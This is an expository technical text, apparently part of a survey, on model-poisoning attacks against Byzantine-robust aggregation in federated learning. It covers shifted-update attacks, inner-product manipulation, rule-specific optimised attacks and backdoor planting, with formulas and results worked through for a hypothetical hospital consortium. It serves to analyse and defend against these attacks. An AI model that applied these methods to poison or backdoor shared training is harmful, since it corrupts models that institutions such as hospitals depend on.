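| 25 | 11 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 27 (Bulyan's second step) | 12 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

The experiments had 51 clients, normally with 12 attackers. Either formula then gives a limit well below 1 standard deviation, but the attackers used shifts of 1 to 1.5. Baruch and colleagues justify 1.5 as a cautious reduction from 1.75, although 1.75 comes from the example with 24 attackers.

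The gap narrows for Bulyan if all 12 hostile updates are among the 27 it selects. The attackers then need only two of the 15 honest values to lie further out than the shifted value, which allows a $z$ of up to 1.11. If the median is the shifted value, the three values nearest to it are also copies of it, so Bulyan returns exactly what the attackers sent.

The limit is also a poor predictor of how much damage a shift does. *FedSECA* tested the attack in a cross-silo setting, where the clients are a few institutions such as hospitals, and found that the $z$ computed from the number of clients was ineffective. Its attackers instead used a $z$ above 1, chosen based on its effect on training without a defense.

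### Why Krum picks the shifted update

Krum has no median to capture, but the attack works on it for a geometric reason. Suppose that the noise in honest updates is independent and equally large in every coordinate. Two honest updates then differ by the noise of both. The shifted update is a mean and has almost no noise of its own, so it differs from an honest update by the noise of one, plus the shift. The expected squared distances are:

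- between two honest updates, $2d\sigma^2$;
- between an honest update and a shifted one, $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$;
- between two shifted copies, 0.

When $z$ is below 1, the shifted update is closer to every honest update than the honest updates are to each other, so Krum ranks it as the most typical.

In the consortium, Krum adds up the squared distances to each update's 37 nearest neighbours. At $z = 1$, every distance is $2d\sigma^2$ except those between copies. A shifted update has 11 copies at distance zero and 26 honest neighbours, while all 37 neighbours of an honest update are at the full distance:

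$$\text{shifted: } 11 \cdot 0 + 26 \cdot 2d\sigma^2 = 52\,d\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{honest: } 37 \cdot 2d\sigma^2 = 74\,d\sigma^2$$

Krum selects the vector with the lowest score, which here is the attackers', and discards the vectors from all 39 honest hospitals. A single attacker could do the same with a $z$ slightly below 1.

With 12 attackers, the shifted update keeps the lower score if $26(1+z^2) < 74$, or $z$ is below about 1.36. The same inequality covers the 2018 attack, since only the total length of the change matters. In a model with a million parameters, the attackers can move every parameter by up to 1.36$\sigma$ or a single one by up to about 1,360$\sigma$. Both changes have a length of 1.36$\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, far below the 23.5$\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ that Krum's proof allows.

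A server could look for identical updates, but the attackers can easily avoid sending them. If each attacker adds independent noise of 0.3$\sigma$ per parameter, no two of their updates match, and their score at $z = 1$ rises only from 52 to about 56.

### The experiments of 2019

Baruch and colleagues used the same two networks as El Mhamdi and colleagues: a digit classifier with about 80,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about a million. Without attackers, these reached 96.1% and 59.6% accuracy.

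An initial experiment measured the damage by applying the shift to all 51 clients and averaging the results. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a full standard deviation lowered it to 20.9%. The digit classifier, which has a much easier task, still reached 82.4% at one standard deviation. The proposed explanation is that clients quickly agree on the gradient in an easy task, so the standard deviation is small and the shift is too. These accuracy figures don't show whether honest updates in such experiments agreed closely enough to meet the variance condition.

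In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a fifth of the clients were hostile and sent updates shifted by one standard deviation. The reported drops in accuracy must be relative, because a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points.

| Rule | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy left, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
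| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The model trained with Krum performed about as well as the one trained with every client shifted by a full standard deviation. The geometry implies this result if Krum picks the attackers' vector in nearly every round. Even when only 5% of the clients were hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

The trimmed mean in these runs averages the values nearest the median, as Bulyan's second step does, and is not the version that Yin and colleagues analysed. Bulyan contains the same step but did worse than this trimmed mean because its selection step throws away honest updates and keeps the hostile ones, so the attackers' share is larger when trimming starts.

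On the digits, 12 attackers shifted their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, and Krum again did worst. The simple geometry does not predict this, because Krum picks the update with the lowest score, and the shifted update would score 84.5 while an honest one would score 74. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious update anyway, presumably because the noise in real updates is neither independent nor equal across clients and parameters.

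A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues thought the experiments were too small to validate an attack, because they used a few models, small data sets and one fixed number of clients. The reviewer also objected to their claim to have defeated all existing defences, because they had not tested DRACO, a 2018 method in which several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can correct false ones. DRACO would be little help to hospitals that aren't allowed to share their records, because those machines need the same data.

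Later work has confirmed that the attack is hard to resist. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls it the hardest attack from earlier papers. Its CIFAR-10 model was much better, reaching 91.7% accuracy with only honest clients. In March 2026, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* still used the attack to test a new method.

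### Planting a backdoor

Lower accuracy may alert the server. The attackers can instead use the permitted range to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model err on inputs they chose while its ordinary accuracy stays normal. Baruch and colleagues start from the estimated mean $\mu$ and train a model $v$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{v_j-\mu_j}{z\,\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

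The first term is the model's error on the backdoor inputs, measured against the labels the attackers want. The second penalises parameters far from the mean, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Finally, the attackers clip every parameter to within $z\sigma_j$ of the mean, and all send the result.

In the experiments, 12 of the 51 clients were hostile, and both $z$ and $\alpha$ were 0.2. This shift is below even the strict limit of 0.36 and much smaller than the shifts that ruined accuracy.

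In one test, the attackers tried to make the model give a single training image a wrong label of their choice. It did so more than 95% of the time during training, including in the rounds with the best overall accuracy. The digit classifier lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 model lost 1.7 points under the trimmed mean and 5.4 under Bulyan.

In a harder test, the attackers wanted the model to assign any image to class 0 if it had a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in its upper left corner.

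| Rule | Success, digits | Success, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy under Bulyan by 7.7 points. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training a model for a new task would probably not notice the drop, because it would not know what accuracy to expect. The 51 hospitals would be in this position if they had no earlier model to compare with.

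### Why plain averaging did best

Plain averaging did better than all three robust rules in the CIFAR-10 attack and in the pattern test. It uses every honest update, so if attackers shift 12 of the 51 updates by one standard deviation, the average moves by only about 0.24 of a standard deviation.

In this attack, many of the updates or values that the robust rules discard are honest. If the noise is normal and $z = 1$, the attackers' 12 high values move the consortium's median up to the fourteenth-highest honest value, a shift of about 0.39 standard deviations. The trimmed mean of Yin and colleagues shifts by about as much. The version of the trimmed mean that averages the 27 values nearest the median shifts by a little over half a standard deviation, because most of the attackers' copies are among the 27. Krum shifts by a full standard deviation.

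Attackers do not need to disguise their values when the server uses the median or Yin and colleagues' trimmed mean. Raising one client's value can never lower the output of either rule, so 12 extremely high values do at least as much harm as 12 modest ones. They would shift the median by the same 0.39$\sigma$ and the trimmed mean by about 0.51$\sigma$. The error bound of Yin and colleagues includes a term for such a shift, so this does not contradict their theorems. Krum and Bulyan would discard extreme values but accept modest ones, so the attackers can send one modest vector without knowing which rule the server uses.

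Averaging is still not a safe choice. It did well because the attackers had kept their changes small to get past the other rules. When Baruch and colleagues raised $z$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.5 on the digits, the pattern backdoor succeeded every time under averaging, and ordinary accuracy was still 95.6%.

Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers can also prepare for both cases by using one client against averaging and the rest against the robust rules. In the consortium, one compromised hospital could send an extreme vector, enough to take over an average, while the other 11 would send the shifted update. At $z = 1$ their Krum score would rise from 52 to 54, still well below the honest score of 74.

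## How can an aggregate close to the true gradient still point the wrong way?

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* has the same sign in every round, whatever the direction of the gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, aimed the hostile updates directly against the gradient instead. Every attacker sends the same vector,

$$-\epsilon\,\bar v, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{\text{honest } i} V_i$$

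which is the mean of the $h$ honest updates, reversed and multiplied by a positive number $\epsilon$. They call this inner-product manipulation, because it aims to make the inner product of the aggregate $A$ and the true gradient $g$ negative, so that a small step raises the model's error instead of lowering it.

An aggregate $A$ can lie within a proven distance $r$ of the true gradient $g$ and still point the wrong way if $r$ is larger than the length of $g$. Suppose there is a single parameter and $r = 1$. If the gradient is 3, the aggregate must lie between 2 and 4, so the step goes the right way. If the gradient is 0.5, the aggregate can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so the step may go the wrong way. Late in training, the gradient has shrunk but the noise in the honest updates has not. Because $r$ depends on that noise, this is when a bound on distance is least informative about direction.

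Recent proofs have the same limitation. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) combines robust aggregation with a newer training method called Muon. Its guarantee that a small step lowers the model's error holds only while the length of the true gradient is more than twice the distance between that gradient and the aggregate.

### Reversing the median

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two hostile clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The median still limits the attackers' influence as intended, since it is an honest client's value and only 0.2 from the honest mean, whereas the plain average would be −1.14. If every honest value were larger by 1, the same attack would still put the median 0.2 below the honest mean, but the median would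 be 0.9, which has the right sign.

Their Theorem 1 extends the example to the worst case, $n = 2f+1$, where honest clients outnumber hostile ones by one. The honest updates must have the same expectation $g$ and a variance of at least $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. If

$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}}$$

then, according to the theorem, some set of hostile updates makes the expected inner product negative. In the proof, the attackers treat each parameter separately. Where $g_j$ is positive, they all send values below every honest value. The $f$ hostile values then fill the bottom of the sorted list, and the median is the smallest honest value. A bound from the statistics of sorted samples is supposed to place the expectation of that value at least $\sigma/\sqrt{h-1}$ below $g_j$, and therefore below zero.

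This last step fails for some distributions, because the bound applies to the standard deviation of the values drawn, not of the distribution they come from. Suppose 12 of 25 clients are hostile and each honest client sends 20 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. The honest mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.36, so the theorem's condition holds, since 1 is less than 1.26. But no honest value is negative, so the hostile clients cannot make the median negative.

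For normally distributed noise, the theorem is true but very conservative. It guarantees a reversal only where the gradient is smaller than 0.29$\sigma$. The smallest of 13 honest values lies on average 1.67$\sigma$ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the expected median wherever the gradient is smaller than 1.67$\sigma$.

The 51 hospitals are better off than this worst case. The 12 attackers among them can move the median by about 0.39$\sigma$ per parameter, so they can reverse its sign only where the gradient is smaller than 0.39$\sigma$ in magnitude. Whether the inner product stays positive depends on how much of the gradient's length lies in the other parameters.

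### Reversing Krum

Krum discards vectors that are far from the others, so the attackers have to send a short reversed vector instead of an extreme one. In a second example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three hostile clients all send −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, and returns the value with the lowest score. For a hostile value, the other two hostile values are at distance zero and the two nearest honest values add 0.01 and 0.0144, for a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1. If the attackers had sent −1, their score would have been 2.04 and Krum would have returned 0.14.

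Theorem 2 covers $n = 2f+3$, where Krum faces the largest number of attackers it permits. Its conditions are:

- the honest updates have the same expectation $g$, and each lies within $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ of their mean $\bar v$;
- any two honest updates are at least a distance $\beta$ apart, and $\epsilon\lVert\bar v\rVert \leq \beta$;
- the number of honest clients satisfies $h > 2(\epsilon+2)^2/\epsilon^2 + 2$.

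Krum then selects the hostile vector, and its expected output is $-\epsilon g$.

The proof compares the scores Krum gives to hostile and honest updates. Krum scores each update by the distances to its $h-2$ nearest neighbours. A hostile vector has $h-4$ copies of itself at distance zero, so only two honest updates contribute to its score, which is at most $2(\epsilon+2)^2\lVert\bar v\rVert^2$ regardless of the number of clients. An honest update's $h-2$ neighbours are all at least $\epsilon\lVert\bar v\rVert$ away, so its score grows with the number of clients and eventually exceeds the hostile vector's score.

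The conditions are hard to meet together. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem applies only if there are more than 884 honest clients. A larger $\epsilon$ requires fewer clients, but the honest updates must be further apart, which is hard if they all lie within $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ of their mean. With 14 honest clients, only values of $\epsilon$ between about 1.38 and 1.47 satisfy every condition. Xie and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that a successful $\epsilon$ may be easier to find in practice.

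### The experiments

Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, each of which computed its gradient from 50 images per round. They let training make some progress before starting the attack. In each later round, they replaced 12 randomly chosen honest gradients when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum, the largest numbers the two rules permit. They ran each experiment ten times.

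Under the median, training failed at $\epsilon = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. It also stalled at $\epsilon = 0$, when the hostile clients sent only zeros. The median withstood the attack only at $\epsilon = -10$, when the hostile vectors pointed along the gradient.

Attackers can control the median without the extreme values used in the proof of Theorem 1, which explains the failures at 0.1 and 0. When 12 of 25 values are identical, that value is the median unless all 13 honest values lie on the same side of it. If honest values are equally likely to fall on either side, this happens for only one parameter in 4,096, so for almost all parameters the median is exactly the value the attackers sent.

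Krum failed for small values of $\epsilon$ and held for a large one. The table compares these results with two calculations. One is the plain average under the same attack, for which *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a formula. Written as a multiple of the honest mean, it is

$$\frac{n - f(1+\epsilon)}{n}$$

The other value is the ratio of the spread of the honest updates to the gradient's length above which the reversed vector gets the lowest Krum score. Like the geometry of the shifted update, it assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in every coordinate.

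| $\epsilon$ | Plain average, as a multiple of the honest mean | Krum picks the reversed vector if the spread exceeds | Krum in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 33% | failed |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 45% | failed |
| 1 | 0.12 | 61% | failed |
| 10 | −3.84 | about 700% | held |

In the three cases where Krum failed, a server that averaged the updates would still have moved in the right direction, though more slowly. The average reverses direction only when $\epsilon$ exceeds $n/f - 1$, which is 1.27 here and 3.25 for the hospitals.

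Earlier tests had missed these weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues tried a reversed gradient against Krum, but they made it so large that it was easy to discard. Yin and colleagues tested the median against machines with swapped digit labels. An effective attacker puts every hostile value on the same side of the honest ones, but Xie and colleagues think machines with swapped labels very likely send values on both sides, which partly cancel out.

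The attack's effect depends heavily on the share of hostile clients. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. With 11 of 25 clients hostile, the best accuracy was about 20% under the median and about 10% under Krum, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With five hostile clients, the attack had almost no effect. On a digit classifier with 12 of 51 clients hostile, it had no tangible effect on Krum.

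That last test has the same numbers as the hospital consortium, but it is little reassurance for hospitals that use the original Krum, because El-Mhamdi and colleagues used Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum here averages the 37 updates with the lowest scores. At least 25 of these are honest, so the average keeps roughly 64% of the gradient's length even if it includes all 12 hostile vectors. By the table's geometry, the original Krum would pick the reversed vector if the hospitals' spread exceeded 81% of the gradient's length.

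Researchers still use the attack as a test. *Giskard* (2026) used it on a system that computes a median without revealing the individual updates, with 25 of 100 parties hostile. The system's accuracy stayed close to that of other robust rules as long as the parties' data differed only moderately. The test gave the attackers the honest updates, which the real system would hide. As with the shifted update, the 12 compromised hospitals could work without those updates by using the mean of their own honest gradients.

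### Did the earlier theorems' assumptions hold?

Xie and colleagues say they can break the median and Krum "even when the assumptions and theorems presented in these papers are valid". That claim is defensible for the median but wrong for Krum.

Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the median and the true gradient by $\Delta$, so the median can point the wrong way only where the gradient is shorter than $\Delta$. For neural networks, their theorem guarantees only that training will at some point reach a gradient of length at most $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$, which does not rule out reversals where the gradient is shorter than $\Delta$. If the error function is strongly convex, the theorem also guarantees that the model stays near the minimum in later rounds, so reversed steps could stop it from settling at the minimum but could not drive it far away.

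However, the CIFAR-10 runs do not show the attack working under that theorem, because they do not meet the theorem's precondition. With 12 of 25 clients Byzantine, the Byzantine fraction alone takes up 0.48 of the allowed 0.5. That leaves 0.02 for the term that depends on the number of parameters, and this term is normally far larger than 0.02 even for a model with one parameter.

Krum's Proposition 1, by contrast, guarantees a positive inner product, so an attack that makes it negative proves that at least one of the proposition's conditions failed. Eleven attackers among 25 clients are within the limit, and the honest clients in these experiments all drew their samples from the same distribution. That leaves the variance condition. For these numbers,

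$$\eta(25, 11)^2 = 2\cdot 14 + 22\cdot\frac{12 + 11\cdot 13}{1} = 3438, \qquad \eta(25, 11) \approx 58.6$$

so the honest spread would have to stay below 1.7% of the gradient's length. In the table, even the easiest reversal needs a spread of 33%, about twenty times the limit.

Theorem 2 also implicitly assumes that the variance condition fails. It requires any two honest updates to be at least $\epsilon\lVert\bar v\rVert$ apart. With 14 honest clients and the smallest $\epsilon$ that the theorem allows, this implies a spread of at least 98% of the gradient's length. In the example with nine clients, the spread is about 84% of the mean, while Krum's limit is 8.9%. In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the spread in settings nearly identical to those in Xie and colleagues' experiments. They found it so far above the limit that they doubted whether those experiments had met the condition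 either.

Xie and colleagues themselves remark that nobody can guarantee Krum's variance condition as training converges. This is a good reason not to rely on the condition, but it also means the attack on Krum succeeds because the condition does not hold.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta had themselves proved a year earlier, in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, that the median has a positive inner product with the true gradient if the updates meet a variance condition. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, the spread must be below 28% of the gradient's length. Theorem 1 applies only when the spread is more than 346%, so the two results don't conflict. A consortium that cites Yin and colleagues for the median is relying on a bound that permits reversals. Citing the 2018 result instead would give it a guarantee of direction, but it would have to show that the hospitals' updates meet the variance condition.

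### The revised definition of tolerance

Xie and colleagues do not argue that the earlier guarantees are wrong. They argue that bounds on distance are "not enough to secure distributed synchronous SGD", which is the kind of training described here, with gradients from random samples and all clients reporting in each round. They propose to call an aggregation rule $F$ tolerant if

$$\langle g,\ \mathbb{E}\,F(V_1, \ldots, V_n)\rangle \geq 0$$

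for honest updates with expectation $g$ and any $f$ hostile ones.

This test is useful for finding failures, but passing it proves little. A server that always outputs zero passes, although Yin and colleagues had dismissed such a server as useless. A rule whose output points the right way on average but is occasionally enormous also passes. The older definition of $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience excludes both.

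Replacing the median or Krum with another rule that ignores earlier rounds would not remove the problem. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that any method that ignores which client sent what in earlier rounds can fail to reach the minimum, even on a strongly convex problem. The remaining error is at least of the order of $(f/n)\,s^2/\mu$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance of a whole update and $\mu$ measures the curvature. If the hostile clients change from round to round, as they did in the CIFAR-10 experiments, this limit applies to every method. The same hospitals would probably stay compromised for some time, so the server could use their history.

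Theorists have since returned to bounding distance, but now relative to the spread of the honest updates. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, require the squared distance between the aggregate and the honest mean to be at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. They prove that this property alone cannot guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of $\kappa s^2$ when clients send plain gradients. Their proof constructs an aggregation rule whose error stays within the bound but points in the same direction every round, so training settles in the wrong place.

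No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 12/27, or 0.44, when 12 of 51 hospitals are compromised. Even with the best possible rule, this kind of bound cannot guarantee the direction of a step when the honest mean is shorter than about two thirds of the honest spread.

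## What happens when the attacker optimises against a known rule?

Xie and colleagues reversed the honest mean and tried a few fixed values of $\epsilon$ to see which a rule would let through. An attacker who knows the rule can do better by calculating the most damaging submissions under that rule in each round. Fang, Cao and colleagues worked out how to do this for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019, published at USENIX Security 2020).

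### The attacker's problem

Clients in this paper send model weights. Let $w$ be the model that the server would compute if every client were honest, and $w'$ the model it computes under attack. For each parameter $j$, let $s_j$ be 1 if honest training would have raised the parameter in this round and −1 if it would have lowered it. The attackers choose their $f$ submissions to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j\,(w_j - w'_j)$$

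where $w'$ has to be what the aggregation rule actually returns for those submissions. The sum grows whenever the attack moves a parameter against the direction of honest training. Every parameter counts equally, whether honest training would have changed it a lot or hardly at all.

Fang and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, which aims for the largest total change in the parameters regardless of direction. They compared it with the directed attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Under the trimmed mean, the simpler attack left the error rate at 10%, slightly below the 12% without any attack, while the directed attack raised it to 52%. Under the median, the error rate was 12% with the simpler attack and 29% with the directed one. Only Krum failed against both, with error rates of 87% and 80% respectively.

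### Krum: one number to maximise

Krum returns a single client's submission unchanged, so the attackers only have to get one crafted model selected. Searching over all possible models is too hard, so Fang and colleagues consider only models of the form

$$w'_1 = w_0 - \lambda s$$

where $w_0$ is the model that the server sent out at the start of the round. The crafted model moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction, and the attackers want the largest $\lambda$ that Krum will still accept. They calculate an upper bound from the distances between the honest models, check whether Krum would pick the crafted model at that value, and halve $\lambda$ until it does. If $\lambda$ drops below 0.00001, they give up.

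The other compromised clients send near-copies of the crafted model, with small random differences so that the server does not receive identical submissions. As in the earlier attacks on Krum, these close neighbours lower the crafted model's score.

For the independent, equal noise assumed in the earlier calculations, the largest $\lambda$ that Krum accepts is again about 1.36$\sigma$ when the true gradient is close to zero. The halving search can return a value well below the largest accepted $\lambda$. Suppose the honest mean moves every parameter by 0.1$\sigma$ and the attackers push in exactly the opposite direction. Krum would then accept any $\lambda$ up to 1.26$\sigma$, but the search starts at 2.69$\sigma$, fails there and at 1.35$\sigma$, and returns 0.67$\sigma$.

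All this requires full knowledge, where the attackers can see every honest model. With partial knowledge, they see only the models that their own compromised clients would have sent if honest. They use the average of these models to guess $s$, and run the search as if their own clients were the whole honest population. If no value of $\lambda$ works, they add more copies of the crafted model until some value does.

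### Trimmed mean and median: just past the honest extremes

Against the trimmed mean, the attackers don't need to search for the values to send. They all send values below the lowest honest one if honest training would raise a parameter, and above the highest if it would lower it. Fang and colleagues state that no other choice gives a larger directed change in that round.

The attack works even though the server discards all of these hostile values. When 12 hospitals send values below all the others, the trimmed mean removes those 12 and also the 12 highest honest values. It then averages the 27 lowest of the 39 honest values, which produces the shift of about 0.51$\sigma$ calculated earlier. The result is the same however far out the hostile values lie, but in the experiments the attackers kept them within a factor of two of the honest extreme in case the server also looked for outliers.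 The same submissions also work against the median.

Attackers with partial knowledge estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation from their own clients and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, a value three standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all 39 honest hospitals' values about 95% of the time.

Guessing the direction is harder. In one test with a neural network and the trimmed mean, 20 attackers among 100 clients guessed it correctly for 76% of the parameters, and 10 attackers among 50 clients did so for 72%. For the remaining quarter or so, the attack pushes the parameters in the direction they were already moving.

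### Results against optimised and crude attacks

In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them compromised in every round, and averaged each result over 50 runs. They used four data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), CH-MNIST (tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer), and the Wisconsin breast cancer data. They trained neural networks on all four, and on MNIST they also trained a logistic regression, a simple model with a convex error function.

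For comparison, they ran two crude attacks. In one, each compromised client sent values drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' models. In the other, each compromised client followed the normal training procedure but used wrong labels, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8, and so on. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model misclassified.

| Model and data | Rule | No attack | Random noise | Flipped labels | Optimised, partial knowledge | Optimised, full knowledge |
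|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Krum | 14 | 13 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| | Median | 13 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| Neural network, MNIST | Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Neural network, tissue images | Krum | 29 | 30 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
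| | Median | 17 | 20 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Krum did worst in all three cases. On the clothing images, its error rate rose from 16% to 90% when the attacker had partial knowledge, the same as guessing among ten classes. The trimmed mean and the median reached 21% to 29% there, up from about 10%. On the breast cancer data, every rule's error rate rose from 2–3% without an attack to 14–18% with one. We can infer little about hospitals from those runs, because the data set has only 455 training records, or four to five per client.

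For normally distributed values, 20 attackers among 100 clients can shift the trimmed mean by about 0.42$\sigma$ and the median by 0.32$\sigma$. This matches the results for logistic regression, where the median resisted the attack better than the trimmed mean, but not those for the neural network trained on the same digits, where the median did worse.

The crude attacks had almost no effect on the logistic regression. They sometimes did real harm to the neural networks, and flipping labels more than doubled the trimmed mean's error on the tissue images, but the optimised attacks always did more damage. More elaborate data poisoning also failed. Fang and colleagues used ten days of computing on a graphics processor to craft 240 training examples that raised a model's error from 10% to 16% when it was trained on pooled data. When they gave these examples to the compromised clients, the error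 under the robust rules rose by at most two percentage points. *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023) found that, in tests modelled on deployed systems, flipping labels did not reduce general accuracy even under plain averaging.

If the hospitals tested a trimmed mean against noise and flipped labels on the logistic regression task, they would measure error rates of 11% and 13%, compared with 12% under no attack. They might reasonably record the test as passed. But the same system, with the same 20 compromised clients, has an error rate of 52% when the attackers design their submissions for the rule and can see the honest models. Attackers who can't see those models still nearly double the error.

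The optimised attacks became effective once more than 10–15% of the clients were compromised, which would be six to eight of the 51 hospitals. Attackers with partial knowledge also raised Bulyan's error on the logistic regression task from 14% to 36% using submissions designed for Krum, even though 20 attackers among 100 clients is within Bulyan's limit.

### Do the proven rates still hold?

Yin and colleagues proved that the error under the median and the trimmed mean shrinks at the best possible rate as clients collect more records. Fang and colleagues say that these rates "still hold" under their attack, but argue that the constants left out of a rate can be large enough for an attack to do serious damage. This reasoning is sound, because an experiment at a single value of $N$ cannot contradict a statement about how the error changes as $N$ grows.

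However, the main experiments do not illustrate the point, because they violate an assumption about honest data. Yin and colleagues assume that all honest records come from one distribution, but Fang and colleagues deliberately gave their clients data from different distributions, as is common in federated learning. They divided the clients into ten groups, one for each digit, and sent each image to its own digit's group with a probability of one half, so about half of a client's images show the same digit. The theorems do not cover such clients, so we cannot use the 52% error rate to judge how large the hidden constants are.

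Fang and colleagues did use identically distributed data in one experiment, which compared their attack with the 240 crafted examples. They split 6,000 digits at random among 100 clients, 60 each, and trained a logistic regression.

| Rule | Error without attack | Optimised, partial knowledge | Optimised, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 54% | 69% |
| Krum | 23% | 85% | 89% |
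| Trimmed mean | 12% | 27% | 32% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 21% |

Krum failed just as badly as before. The full-knowledge attack added 20 points for the trimmed mean and 8 for the median, half what it added on the uneven data. The partial-knowledge attack was no weaker than before, perhaps because the attackers' own clients are a better guide to the others when everyone's data are alike. The comparison is rough, since this experiment also used a tenth as many images.

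Plain averaging did much worse here than the trimmed mean and the median, whereas Baruch and colleagues found the reverse with their modest shifts. The attackers sent values designed for the trimmed mean, which in the partial-knowledge case were three to four standard deviations from the mean, and plain averaging includes such values in full.

Even with identically distributed data, the theorem for the trimmed mean is too loose for an attack to contradict. For this model's 7,850 parameters, the calculation used earlier for the hospitals gives a bound more than 100 times the length of a gradient whose coordinates are all as large as $v$. The model also has far too many parameters for the median's theorem to apply.

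### Attacks that do not need to know the rule

Keeping their rule secret would help protect the hospitals against the attack of Fang and colleagues. When the attackers prepared for the trimmed mean but the server used Krum, the error stayed at 14%. When they prepared for Krum but the server used the trimmed mean, the error rose only from 12% to 15%.

In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, removed this dependence. Their attackers start from the average $\bar v$ of the honest updates they know and send

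$$m = \bar v + \gamma p$$

where $p$ is a fixed direction and $\gamma$ is as large as possible. They tried three directions: the reverse of the average, the reverse of its signs, and minus the standard deviation of each parameter. An attacker who knows the rule increases $\gamma$ to the point where the attack on that rule works best. One who does not know it uses a general limit, based on the idea that robust rules discard updates lying outside the group of honest ones.

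The **Min-Max** attack requires that the hostile update be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert m - V_i \rVert \;\leq\; \max_{i,j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert$$

The **Min-Sum** attack limits the sum of squared distances to the honest updates. It must not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert m - V_i \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

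With independent, equal noise, both limits allow a shift of about one standard deviation per parameter, which is what Baruch and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The limits become looser when honest clients differ. Suppose two of the 39 honest hospitals have unusual patients, and their updates lie 3$\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ away from the rest, each in a different direction. Min-Max then allows a shift of about 3.2$\sigma$ per parameter and Min-Sum about 3.1$\sigma$, because the two unusual hospitals' updates now set both limits.

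Such a large shift would fail against Krum, which accepts a shift of at most 1.36$\sigma$ in the consortium. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw this on FEMNIST, a handwriting data set in which each client holds one person's characters. When the attackers could see the honest updates, Min-Max lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points under Krum, but by 79.5 points under Multi-Krum, which averages many updates.

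The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them hostile, and identically distributed data. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off accuracy when the attackers could not see the honest updates. Of the five attacks, only the tailored attack and Fang and colleagues' attack use knowledge of the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | Tailored attack | Shift of Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
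|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
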